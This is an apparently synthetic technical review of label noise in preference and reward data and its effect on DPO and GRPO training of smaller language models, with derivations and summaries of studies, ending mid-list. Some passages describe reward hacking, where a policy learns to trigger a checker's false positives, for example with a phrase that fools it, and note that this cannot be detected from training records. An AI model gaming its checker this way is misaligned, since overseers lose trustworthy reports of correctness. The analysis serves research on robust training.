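# Label noise in preference and reward data, and its effect on policy optimisation in smaller language models

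## Preference data, reward signals and what counts as label noise

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on judgements about its responses, either which of two is better or whether one is right. People, programs or other models make these judgements, and some are wrong. Label noise means labels or rewards that disagree with the judgement they should record. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that noise in the labels becomes noise in the reward, and that the problem is worse when language models produce the labels.

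Researchers disagree about how much harm label noise does. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies, some of which concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough and others that noisy data is destructive. They attribute most of the conflict to the kind of error each study examined. Following one example from its label to the changed model helps show why the kind of error should matter.

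A prompt might ask what an £80 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 10%. One response correctly works out £60 and then £54. Another adds the percentages, takes 35% off and answers £52. The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, gives each response some probability, and training changes those probabilities.

### One preference pair under DPO

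The prompt, the two responses and a label saying that £54 is better make up a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the policy on such pairs directly. For a prompt x, a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

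Here π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. Multiplying it by β gives an implicit reward for the response, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two implicit rewards into a probability that w beats l. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the probability is small and falls as the policy shifts probability from l to w.

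The gradient raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. A flipped label then pushes the policy in the wrong direction as strongly as a correct label pushes it in the right one. Suppose that training on other pairs improves the policy's arithmetic, so that the implicit reward of £54 is two units higher than that of £52. A correct label on this pair now has a weight of 0.12, and a flipped one has 0.88. The weighting concentrates training on pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and a mislabelled pair that the policy orders correctly is indistinguishable from one of these. Removing the weighting does not solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

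An older method trains a reward model on the labels, then uses reinforcement learning to push the policy towards responses that the model scores highly. The reward model scores each response separately and predicts that people will prefer w to l with probability σ(score of w − score of l). Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's distribution over responses moves away from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

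### Eight responses under GRPO

The coat problem has an answer key, so nobody needs to compare responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a checker compares the final answer with the key, or runs generated code against tests, and gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Where answers have no fixed form, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads the response and grades it.

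Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest. A response with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the response takes that same advantage. A positive value makes the response likelier and a negative value makes it less likely. Suppose the policy answers the coat problem eight times, with three answers of £54 and five of £52. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Errors change these numbers in quite different ways:

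| Scoring | Advantage of the £54 responses | Advantage of the £52 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Checker accepts one £52 response | +1.00 | +1.00 for that one, −1.00 for the other four |
| Checker rejects one £54 response | −0.58 for that one, +1.73 for the other two | −0.58 |
| Answer key wrongly says £52 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Answer key wrongly says £417 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer key for a prompt is absurd, no response matches it, so every response in the group gets the same reward and the prompt contributes no gradient. Training rewards mistakes and penalises correct responses when the key matches the policy's most common wrong answer.

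GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping, a method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Clipping uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy produced the sample. Once an update has moved that ratio outside a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The original GRPO combines clipping with a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 samples per question.

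Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show everything a policy can do, so many studies also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight samples and three correct, the coat problem has a pass@1 of 0.375 and a pass@4 of 0.93. On a benchmark of programming problems, the paper's Codex model solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

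### Kinds of label noise

A label can only be wrong relative to some standard. In the coat example, arithmetic provides that standard. For preferences, researchers have to assume a true judgement. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model, used its judgements as the gold standard, and counted any label that contradicted them as noisy. This makes controlled experiments possible, but it means treating one model's judgements as the truth.

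In RLVR, a false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it does not reward. Theorists often combine the two error rates into one number, J, which is one minus their sum. Either error can come from the answer key or the checker. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, regard faulty checkers as engineering problems that people can often fix, and wrong answer keys as the lasting bottleneck.

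In the simplest model of noise, labels flip at random. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines a mislabelled dataset as a clean one in which each label flips with a fixed probability ε, whatever the responses contain. An inattentive annotator might produce noise like this. For RLVR, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random when its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct. The policy cannot learn to cause or avoid such errors, so their rate stays constant throughout training.

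Annotators also make more errors when two responses are nearly equal in quality. Im and Li model this by drawing the correct label with probability σ((R(w) − R(l))/ω), where R is the true reward and ω sets the level of uncertainty. With ω at 1, a pair whose true rewards differ by 3 is mislabelled about 5% of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 0.2 about 45% of the time. Errors are therefore most common where preferring the worse response loses the least true reward. A dataset with 20% of its labels wrong in this way may not do the same damage as one with 20% random flips, which reverse clear-cut pairs as often as close ones.

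Other errors depend on a feature of the response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give the example of AI judges that favour long but factually wrong answers. A checker may reject every answer in an unfamiliar format, or accept any number close enough to the right one. The policy controls the length and format of its responses, so the error rate can change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted near misses in arithmetic, and its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about training step 50. An audit of that checker on the untrained policy's outputs would have missed most of the problem.

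The last kind of noise copies the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using wrong answers it had itself generated as the answer key. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned reward easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, while its outputs became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop. The £52 row of the table above is a single example of this noise, which here affects thousands of problems without a trigger word or odd format to reveal it.

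These distinctions matter for cleaning data as well as for training. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested a leading method for detecting uniform flips on labels whose errors depended on features of the behaviour. The method's performance fell sharply in some settings, and methods with no denoising step beat it in most of them. The reason, that errors with a pattern look more like signal, is general, but the tasks were simulated walking and manipulation, so the result transfers to language models only by analogy.

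### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Nobody can reasonably prefer £52 for the coat, but many prompts leave room for reasonable disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a request for advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Two annotators can disagree about that pair without either making a mistake.

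Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, differing tastes in length were a factor in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, while hallucinations or other errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Majority labels do not record these disagreements. Reward models trained on them scored contested pairs about as decisively as unanimous ones, and training on every individual vote did not solve the problem.

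Re-checking labels can correct errors but cannot resolve disagreements, and a filter that drops contested pairs removes some annotators' views along with the mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that, when votes are pooled, the way developers combine valid but conflicting judgements determines which interpretations the model learns from. Separating error from disagreement is hard even with close attention to each item. To do this, *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, relies on annotators' explanations of their labels and a later round of validation. It notes that the field still lacks a theory for distinguishing error from legitimate variation.

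*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues for a third possibility, that some annotators have no preference about a pair and answer only because the task requires it. Their labels are neither right nor wrong, because there is no preference to match. In training, such labels probably act like random noise, unless annotators share a fallback habit such as picking the longer response. In that case, they act like errors tied to a feature of the response.

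### Residual noise

Developers rarely train on raw labels. They filter out suspicious pairs, use a stronger model to re-check answers, or correct the loss for an estimated error rate. Residual noise is the label noise that remains after these steps.

Pan and colleagues discard the labels that fit worst with those of similar responses, and they bound the true loss on the remaining data by two terms. The first is the mismatch between the model's predictions and the kept labels. The second is a noise term, equal to the average probability that a kept label is wrong times the largest possible loss. Fitting the kept labels better reduces the mismatch but not the noise term, which shrinks only if the filter selects data that are less likely to be mislabelled.

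Careful checking also leaves some errors undetected. Zhu and Kang wanted a training set in which every answer was wrong, and removed 16.4% of an existing "incorrect" set, mostly because the answers were right. After two rounds of refining an AI judge to do this filtering, they inspected 100 of its decisions by hand and found no errors. That result is still statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, which could mean some 380 bad labels among the 12,769 remaining problems. These errors are unlikely to be a random sample of the original noise. A filter removes the errors it can detect, so those that remain probably include a higher proportion of systematic errors.

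### What "destabilise" can mean

The phrase "noise destabilises training" has at least five different meanings in papers and among practitioners. In the table below, true accuracy means accuracy measured by a trusted standard rather than by the reward the policy trains on.

| Outcome | What happens to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Slower learning | It lags behind a run on clean labels but ends at about the same level |
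| Lower final score | It improves but is still below the clean run when training ends |
| Plateau | It rises and then stalls below the clean level, often with the training reward near its maximum |
| Collapse | It falls during training, often while the training reward keeps rising |
| Variation between seeds | It differs widely between runs that share every setting except the random seed |

The categories in the table can overlap. A delayed run that stops early has a lower final score, so the same noise can look harmless under a long training budget and harmful under a short one. Egashira and colleagues use "plateau" for any run that converges below the clean level, whereas Gupta and Joshi use it only when the true reward stalls while the training reward rises, and list a lower endpoint separately.

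Variation between seeds is the easiest of the five to miss, because it only shows up in repeated runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with an AI judge in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on a mathematics dataset. A single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem. Gao and colleagues used 5 to 10 seeds per setting, but several central results in the RLVR literature rest on a single seed.

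### Smaller models and self-made labels

"Smaller" has no official threshold, but in this literature it mostly means open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small enough for researchers to train many times. Gao and colleagues trained a model of 770 million parameters, Egashira and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 1.7 and 7 billion, and Im and Li used one of 8 billion. Larger models seldom appear as a comparison. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the trained policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a model from the Qwen family. Much of what researchers know about label noise therefore comes from small Qwen models.

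Teams train on model-generated labels mainly to save money. Zhu and Kang describe collecting verifiable answers at scale as labour-intensive, and Egashira and colleagues note that a state-of-the-art model may be too expensive to use as a checker, which makes smaller checkers attractive. The cheapest option is to let the policy label its own training data, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct. For the coat problem, the most frequent of the eight answers was £52. These reasons apply to larger models too, but a team that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter policy because of its budget is unlikely to have money for expert annotators.

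## What theory predicts about training on wrong labels

DPO and GRPO use short formulas to turn labels into updates, so researchers can derive much of a wrong label's effect mathematically. Most of this theory assumes that errors are random and occur at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, if fewer than half the labels are wrong, the errors mostly weaken or slow learning and rarely reverse it. Real training departs from the assumption in several ways, some of which change this conclusion.

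### Flipped pairs under DPO

The margin m is the implicit reward of the truly better response minus that of the worse one, so the policy ranks the pair correctly when m is positive. A correct label pushes the margin up with weight σ(−m), and a flipped label pushes it down with weight σ(m). A flipped label therefore gets more weight the more strongly the policy already favours the better response. In the coat example, the margin is 2, which gives a correct label a weight of 0.12 and a flipped label a weight of 0.88. At a margin of 4, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98.

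With a flip rate of ε, the average push on the margin is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

Random flips therefore subtract a constant from the push, which reaches zero at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For 10% flips, that is ln 9, or about 2.2. Without flips, and with annotators who always agree, the margin would grow forever. Flips limit the margin, but the limit is above zero whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the policy still prefers the better response. Even at a margin of 2.2, with β at the common setting of 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of the better response over the worse one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

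This balance needs correct and flipped labels on the same pair, or on pairs that the policy treats alike. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a flipped pair has no correctly labelled copy to offset it, and a model with enough parameters can reduce its loss by learning the wrong order for that prompt alone. The reference model doesn't prevent this, because the loss on a single labelled pair keeps falling as the policy moves towards the label, for any β.

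The policy tends to memorise wrong labels late in training. Early on, the gradient comes mostly from patterns that many pairs share, and most of those pairs are labelled correctly. Once the policy has learned these patterns, the correctly labelled pairs have small weights in the gradient and the flipped pairs have large ones. If 10% of labels are flipped and the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2 in every pair, the flipped pairs supply 45% of the total weight. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as prone to overfitting and proposes penalising the model for being confident where the preference signal is weak.

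Flipped pairs are also hard to find, because honest annotators sometimes choose the worse response. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that recovering every flip from one label per pair requires margins of order log n, where n is the number of pairs. The logistic model behind DPO gives some intuition. When the margin m is large, an honest annotator chooses the worse response with a probability of about e⁻ᵐ, so about n·e⁻ᵐ honest labels will look like flips. This number drops below one only when m exceeds ln n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. A method that looks for contradictions will therefore mistake many honest labels on close pairs for errors.

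### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, construct a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Let A be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and B the loss with the label reversed. Let C be the loss under the correct label and R the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, so A = C and B = R. Otherwise the two swap. The average of aA − bB is then

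[a(1 − ε) − bε]·C + [aε − b(1 − ε)]·R

Setting the first bracket to 1 and the second to 0 gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 0.2 the two terms have weights of 1.33 and 0.33, and at 0.4 they have weights of 3 and 2. The loss becomes a difference between two large numbers, so its value depends heavily on which labels flipped. Since A and B differ by exactly the margin m, the variance of the loss is ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)².

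| Flip rate | Margin at which ordinary DPO balances | Weights in the corrected loss | Variance of the corrected loss at margin 2 | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.13 and 0.13 | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 and 2 | 24 | 25 times |

The last column comes from a bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features, up to a normalising term. With n pairs and a flip rate of ε, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), so keeping the bound constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, that preferences follow the logistic model, and that the starting policy's responses cover all the features. The bound is an upper limit on the error of the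 corrected method and does not show that ordinary DPO does worse.

The correction also does not prevent memorisation. It is right on average over all the ways the labels might have flipped, but a dataset contains only one of them. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every gradient weight. At a margin of 2 with 20% flips, a correct pair has a weight of 0.45 and a flipped pair has a weight of 1.21. The two push in opposite directions, and correct pairs are four times as common, so the average is 0.12, the same as with clean labels. However, the weight on any one pair never drops below 0.33, even after the policy has fitted its label, and the loss has no lower limit. A flexible model can therefore keep increasing its margin on a wrong label it has memorised. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the parameters.

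An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it, giving the loss (1 − ε)A + εB. This subtracts ε from every gradient weight, so training stops pushing a pair once the policy agrees with its label by a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε). That limits how confidently the policy can memorise a flipped pair, but it also biases the result. With ε = 0.1, on data that already contain 10% flips, the method counts the noise twice, and the average gradient reaches zero at a margin of 1.5 instead of 2.2.

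### How much noise the ranking can survive

For many purposes the size of the margin matters less than its sign. Im and Li bound the risk, meaning the probability that a trained policy ranks a new pair wrongly. For N training pairs and embeddings of dimension d, their theorem states that if

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

then, with high probability,

risk ≤ c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

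where c is a constant and γ measures how tightly the data cluster. The risk stays close to zero up to some flip rate, and that rate approaches 50% as the dataset grows or the clusters tighten. The O hides a constant, so the theorem describes the shape of the relationship and can't certify a particular dataset. To tolerate a flip rate of ε, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. Going from 20% to 40% flips takes nine times the data, the same ratio as in the robust DPO bound. Close to 50% flips, the risk rises roughly in a straight line towards one half.

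The theorem assumes that the model's last layer represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Prompts cluster around one of two sufficiently distant directions, depending on which of two answers is right. The spread around each direction follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. The theorem also assumes that each answer is a single token, that labels are flipped independently, and that training stops while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. It therefore doesn't cover the late stage of training, when memorisation sets in.

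Im and Li tested this theory on short statements from Anthropic's persona evaluations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lengths of the embeddings varied by less than 1%, and each embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its cluster's average (a mean cosine similarity of 0.956). They then trained the model with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a behaviour whose clusters were far apart than for one whose clusters were close together. Separation also depends on the model. For the better-separated behaviour, it was 10.3 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 18.3 in the 8-billion one, and the smaller model was less robust to flipped labels. Long free-form answers fit the theorem's assumptions much less closely than these short statements do.

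### Losses that preserve the ranking

Another approach replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one, for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. The average loss under random flips is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = εK + (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m)

With a symmetric loss, the average loss on noisy labels is the average loss on clean labels, scaled down and shifted by a constant. A reward function that has a lower average loss than another on clean labels therefore also has a lower one on noisy labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this property.

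The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) changes with the margin m, from 1.39 at m = 0 to 2.25 at m = 2. Flipped labels therefore add more loss where the policy is confident. The sigmoid loss σ(−m) is symmetric, because σ(−m) + σ(m) is always 1. At a margin of 2, its gradient weight is 0.10 for both correct and flipped labels, so the more common label determines the direction of the update. The drawback is that the weight is also small for a correctly labelled pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, so the policy learns slowly from its worst mistakes.

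Suppose noisy labels mark the better of two responses as preferred with probability P. Let m be the learned reward of the better response minus that of the worse, and let ℓ be a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. The average loss on that pair is (1 − P)K + (2P − 1)ℓ(m). If P is above one half, a decreasing loss such as the sigmoid gives a lower average at a positive margin than at the matching negative one, so minimising it ranks the pair correctly. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough to improve a policy. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. This shifts probability towards higher-ranked responses, so if the learned reward ranks responses as the true reward does, the average true reward rises. The proof requires the data to cover every pair and the reference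 model to give every response some probability. It guarantees improvement over the reference model, which is weaker than matching a policy trained on clean labels.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, ordinary DPO would also learn the right order, because its balance point is positive. Symmetric losses help when pairs have to share parameters and the model can't give each pair its ideal margin. Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to annotators who err more often in favour of one position than the other, by averaging the two error rates. This is safe if the order of the responses is arbitrary. If the first response always comes from a stronger model, the errors depend on features of the response, and the average rate can be misleading. If most labels are wrong for a recognisable type of pair, such as a long inaccurate answer against a short accurate one, the model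 learns the wrong order even with a symmetric loss.

### Noisy rewards under GRPO

For rewards, the central result is about the gap in advantage between right and wrong responses. Suppose that the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability b. A right response earns a reward with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one does so with probability FP, the false-positive rate. Their average rewards therefore differ by 1 − FN − FP, which is J. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, leaving the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, s. For large groups, *Rate or Fate?* derives

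gap = J/s, where s = √(q(1 − q)) and q = (1 − b)(1 − FN) + b·FP

Here q is the share of responses that earn a reward. In the coat example, b is 0.625 and the clean gap between the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 is 1/0.484, or 2.07. A checker with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives has a J of 0.7 and reduces the gap to 1.46. Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by J alone is exact only for variants of GRPO that skip the division by s.

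The gap determines how b changes. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer. A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a wrong answer at a rate of 1 − b and lowers that of a right one at a rate of b. Weighting these rates by how often each answer occurs, and by its average advantage, gives a push on z of −b(1 − b)·J/s. Since b changes by b(1 − b) per unit of z, the law of motion is

db/dt = −η · (J/s) · b²(1 − b)²

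with η as the learning rate. For any b strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic movement.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

At b = 1 nothing changes, because the policy has no right answers to reinforce. *Rate or Fate?* extends the analysis to prompts with several ways of being right or wrong, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. It concludes that random noise with a positive J affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

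That doubling is only a rough guide, because noise also changes s. When nearly every response is right, clean rewards hardly vary, and dividing by a small s amplifies the rare mistake. False negatives keep s large, so this amplification disappears, and the probability of a wrong answer falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². According to the equation, with a checker that has 10% false negatives and no false positives (J = 0.9), the policy needs about twice as long as on clean rewards to go from 50% wrong answers to 1%, and about five and a half times as long to reach 0.1%.

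False positives cause no such late slowdown, but they did more damage in the experiment in *Rate or Fate?*, which trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with J fixed at 0.3. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.0% with only false negatives, and to 14.6% with only false positives. The paper links this result to the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but those rates predict the opposite order. Early training offers a better explanation. On a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight as in the experiment, the average gap works out at 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. The gap is smaller with false positives because 70% of wrong answers are rewarded, and these far outnumber the right answers.

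*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Average benchmark accuracy was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the formula gives the same gap with either kind of error. Either most of the training prompts were harder than that, or something outside the formula makes false positives more harmful.

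### Flipping one reward or a whole group

Errors at the same rate can also have different effects depending on whether they strike responses separately or together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse what happens when a fault flips every reward in a group at once. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the mean becomes one minus the old mean, every deviation from it changes sign, and the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages A become −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are

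(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At a flip rate of 30%, the average update still points in the right direction but is 40% as large as it would be with correct labels. The comparison within each group is either unchanged or exactly reversed.

Flipping each response's reward independently gives the same expected rewards as flipping whole groups, but GRPO normalises each group after the flips, and an average of normalised values differs from a normalised average. The difference is negligible for the coat group, which has three right answers in eight. There, a 10% flip rate reduces the gap from 2.07 to 1.65 for whole groups and 1.67 for single responses. A mistaken reward is most harmful when right answers are rare. With one right answer in eight, the same flip rate reduces the gap from 3.02 to 2.42 for whole groups and 2.13 for single responses.

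Single-response flips also create updates in groups that would otherwise produce none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they get equal rewards and produce no update, and flipping the whole group keeps the rewards equal. With independent flips at 10%, at least one of the eight earns a reward 57% of the time. If exactly one does, that wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65. These updates cancel on average, because each of the eight is equally likely to be flipped, but they add variance to training. Consistent with this, Plesner and colleagues got a lower best validation reward with single-response flips (0.864) than with whole-group flips (0.891) when training Qwen3 8B at a 10% flip rate. Clean rewards gave 0.900. The single-response figure averages only two seeds.

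Errors shared by a group can also erase the signal. Plesner and colleagues consider a group-wide false-negative fault with probability a and an independent false-positive fault with probability c. The advantages survive with probability (1 − a)(1 − c) and reverse with probability ac. Otherwise, every response gets the same reward and the group contributes nothing. If each fault has a probability of 30%, the advantages survive in 49% of groups, reverse in 9% and vanish in 42%. Swapping a and c leaves these probabilities unchanged, so one cannot tell from an experiment with this kind of noise which error is worse.

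The (1 − 2p) identity is exact for the first update on fresh samples. After that it is only approximate, because the sign of an advantage determines which tokens clipping affects.

### Does noise change only the speed of learning?

The claim that noise affects the speed of learning but not its end point assumes unlimited training, no KL penalty and random errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, training stopped after 1,410 steps, with accuracy at 20.8% on clean rewards, 18.6% at a J of 0.7, and 14.6% or 16.0% at 0.3. The paper leaves open whether the runs would have reached the same accuracy with more training or settled at different levels. Either way, the noisy run ends with a worse model under a fixed training budget.

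The size of the gradient also predicts accuracy poorly. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Training with an exact grader raised accuracy from a prompting baseline of 18.3% to 44.4%. Flipping 10% of labels at random shrinks the expected gradient to 80% of its clean size, but two runs with this noise kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain. Learning curves flatten, so a slower run can catch up. Adam, the usual optimiser, also divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor barely changes the steps. Two seeds are too few to measure the loss of accuracy precisely.

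Small groups add a risk that the law of motion leaves out. *Rate or Fate?* describes the randomness of sampling as a drift, similar to genetic drift, whose size falls with the square root of the group size. As J shrinks, the pull towards right answers weakens, but the drift remains. A run could then drift into a state where the policy almost never produces a right answer, and it would recover very slowly. This may have happened in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. The experiment used a different algorithm, PPO, so it does not test the equation directly.

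A KL penalty changes the end point even in theory. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model's wrong-answer probability, b₀, and training settles where the two forces cancel:

log-odds(b₀) − log-odds(b) = (η/β) · (J/s) · b(1 − b)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gets the coat problem wrong 62.5% of the time and η/β is 10. On clean rewards, the policy settles at 9% wrong answers. With false positives and false negatives both at 25%, it settles at 22%, and further training won't reduce that. But the penalty also prevents total collapse when J is negative. In Gupta and Joshi's runs, which used a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the penalty and the fixed number of epochs probably don't explain all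 of the loss.

The assumption that errors are random matters most. A wrong answer key breaks it because the same error recurs every time the prompt is used. If the key for the coat problem is £52, right answers never earn a reward, so FN is 1 and J for that prompt is −FP, which is negative as long as the policy sometimes answers £52. A dataset can therefore have a high average J while training steadily pushes the policy towards wrong answers on some prompts. How much this harms performance on other prompts depends on what the policy generalises, which a theory that treats each prompt separately cannot predict.

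Error rates also change when the policy can learn to trigger a false positive. The law of motion still gives the direction at each moment, using the current J, but *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the law kept the rates fixed. It also describes a proof that, when two strategies earn the same reward if they succeed, GRPO converges on the one that succeeds more reliably. If the policy could solve a hard problem 40% of the time but fool the checker with a particular phrase every time, GRPO would converge on the phrase.

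Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the policy worse. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is a(1 − h), assuming that the checker never rejects one. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

a · dh/dt > (1 − h) · da/dt

For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share rises from 10% to 30%, correct responses fall from 45% to 42%. The wrong share itself grows exactly when

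(g_H − g_G)·(g_G − g_N) + h‖g_H − g_G‖² > 0

where g_G, g_H and g_N are the directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. An update that teaches the policy to sound confident could do this. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h, so an exploit that has begun to spread tends to spread faster. A strongly negative first term can stop it.

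Either outcome is possible when the false-positive rate starts at 2%, which allows a J of up to 0.98. The analysis assumes a fixed checker and exact gradient ascent on the average reward, which is simpler than GRPO, and the condition can change as the policy changes. Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record, because the checker gives the same rewards whether or not the responses it accepts are correct. Detecting the errors requires judgements from outside the checker.

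## Experiments with flipped preference pairs

The theory predicts that random flips weaken DPO but rarely reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half the pairs. Researchers test this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a known share of pairs and training on the result. They then compare the policy with one trained on the original labels, or with the model before preference training.

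### How much each extra flip costs

In an early experiment of this kind, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to hold helpful conversations. For each prompt the model wrote eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. Their 11-billion-parameter gold reward model then labelled every pair, and they corrupted those labels in three ways:

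- Random noise flips each label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(score gap/γ), as in Im and Li's model of uncertain annotators.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each score before comparing them, as an inaccurate reward model might.

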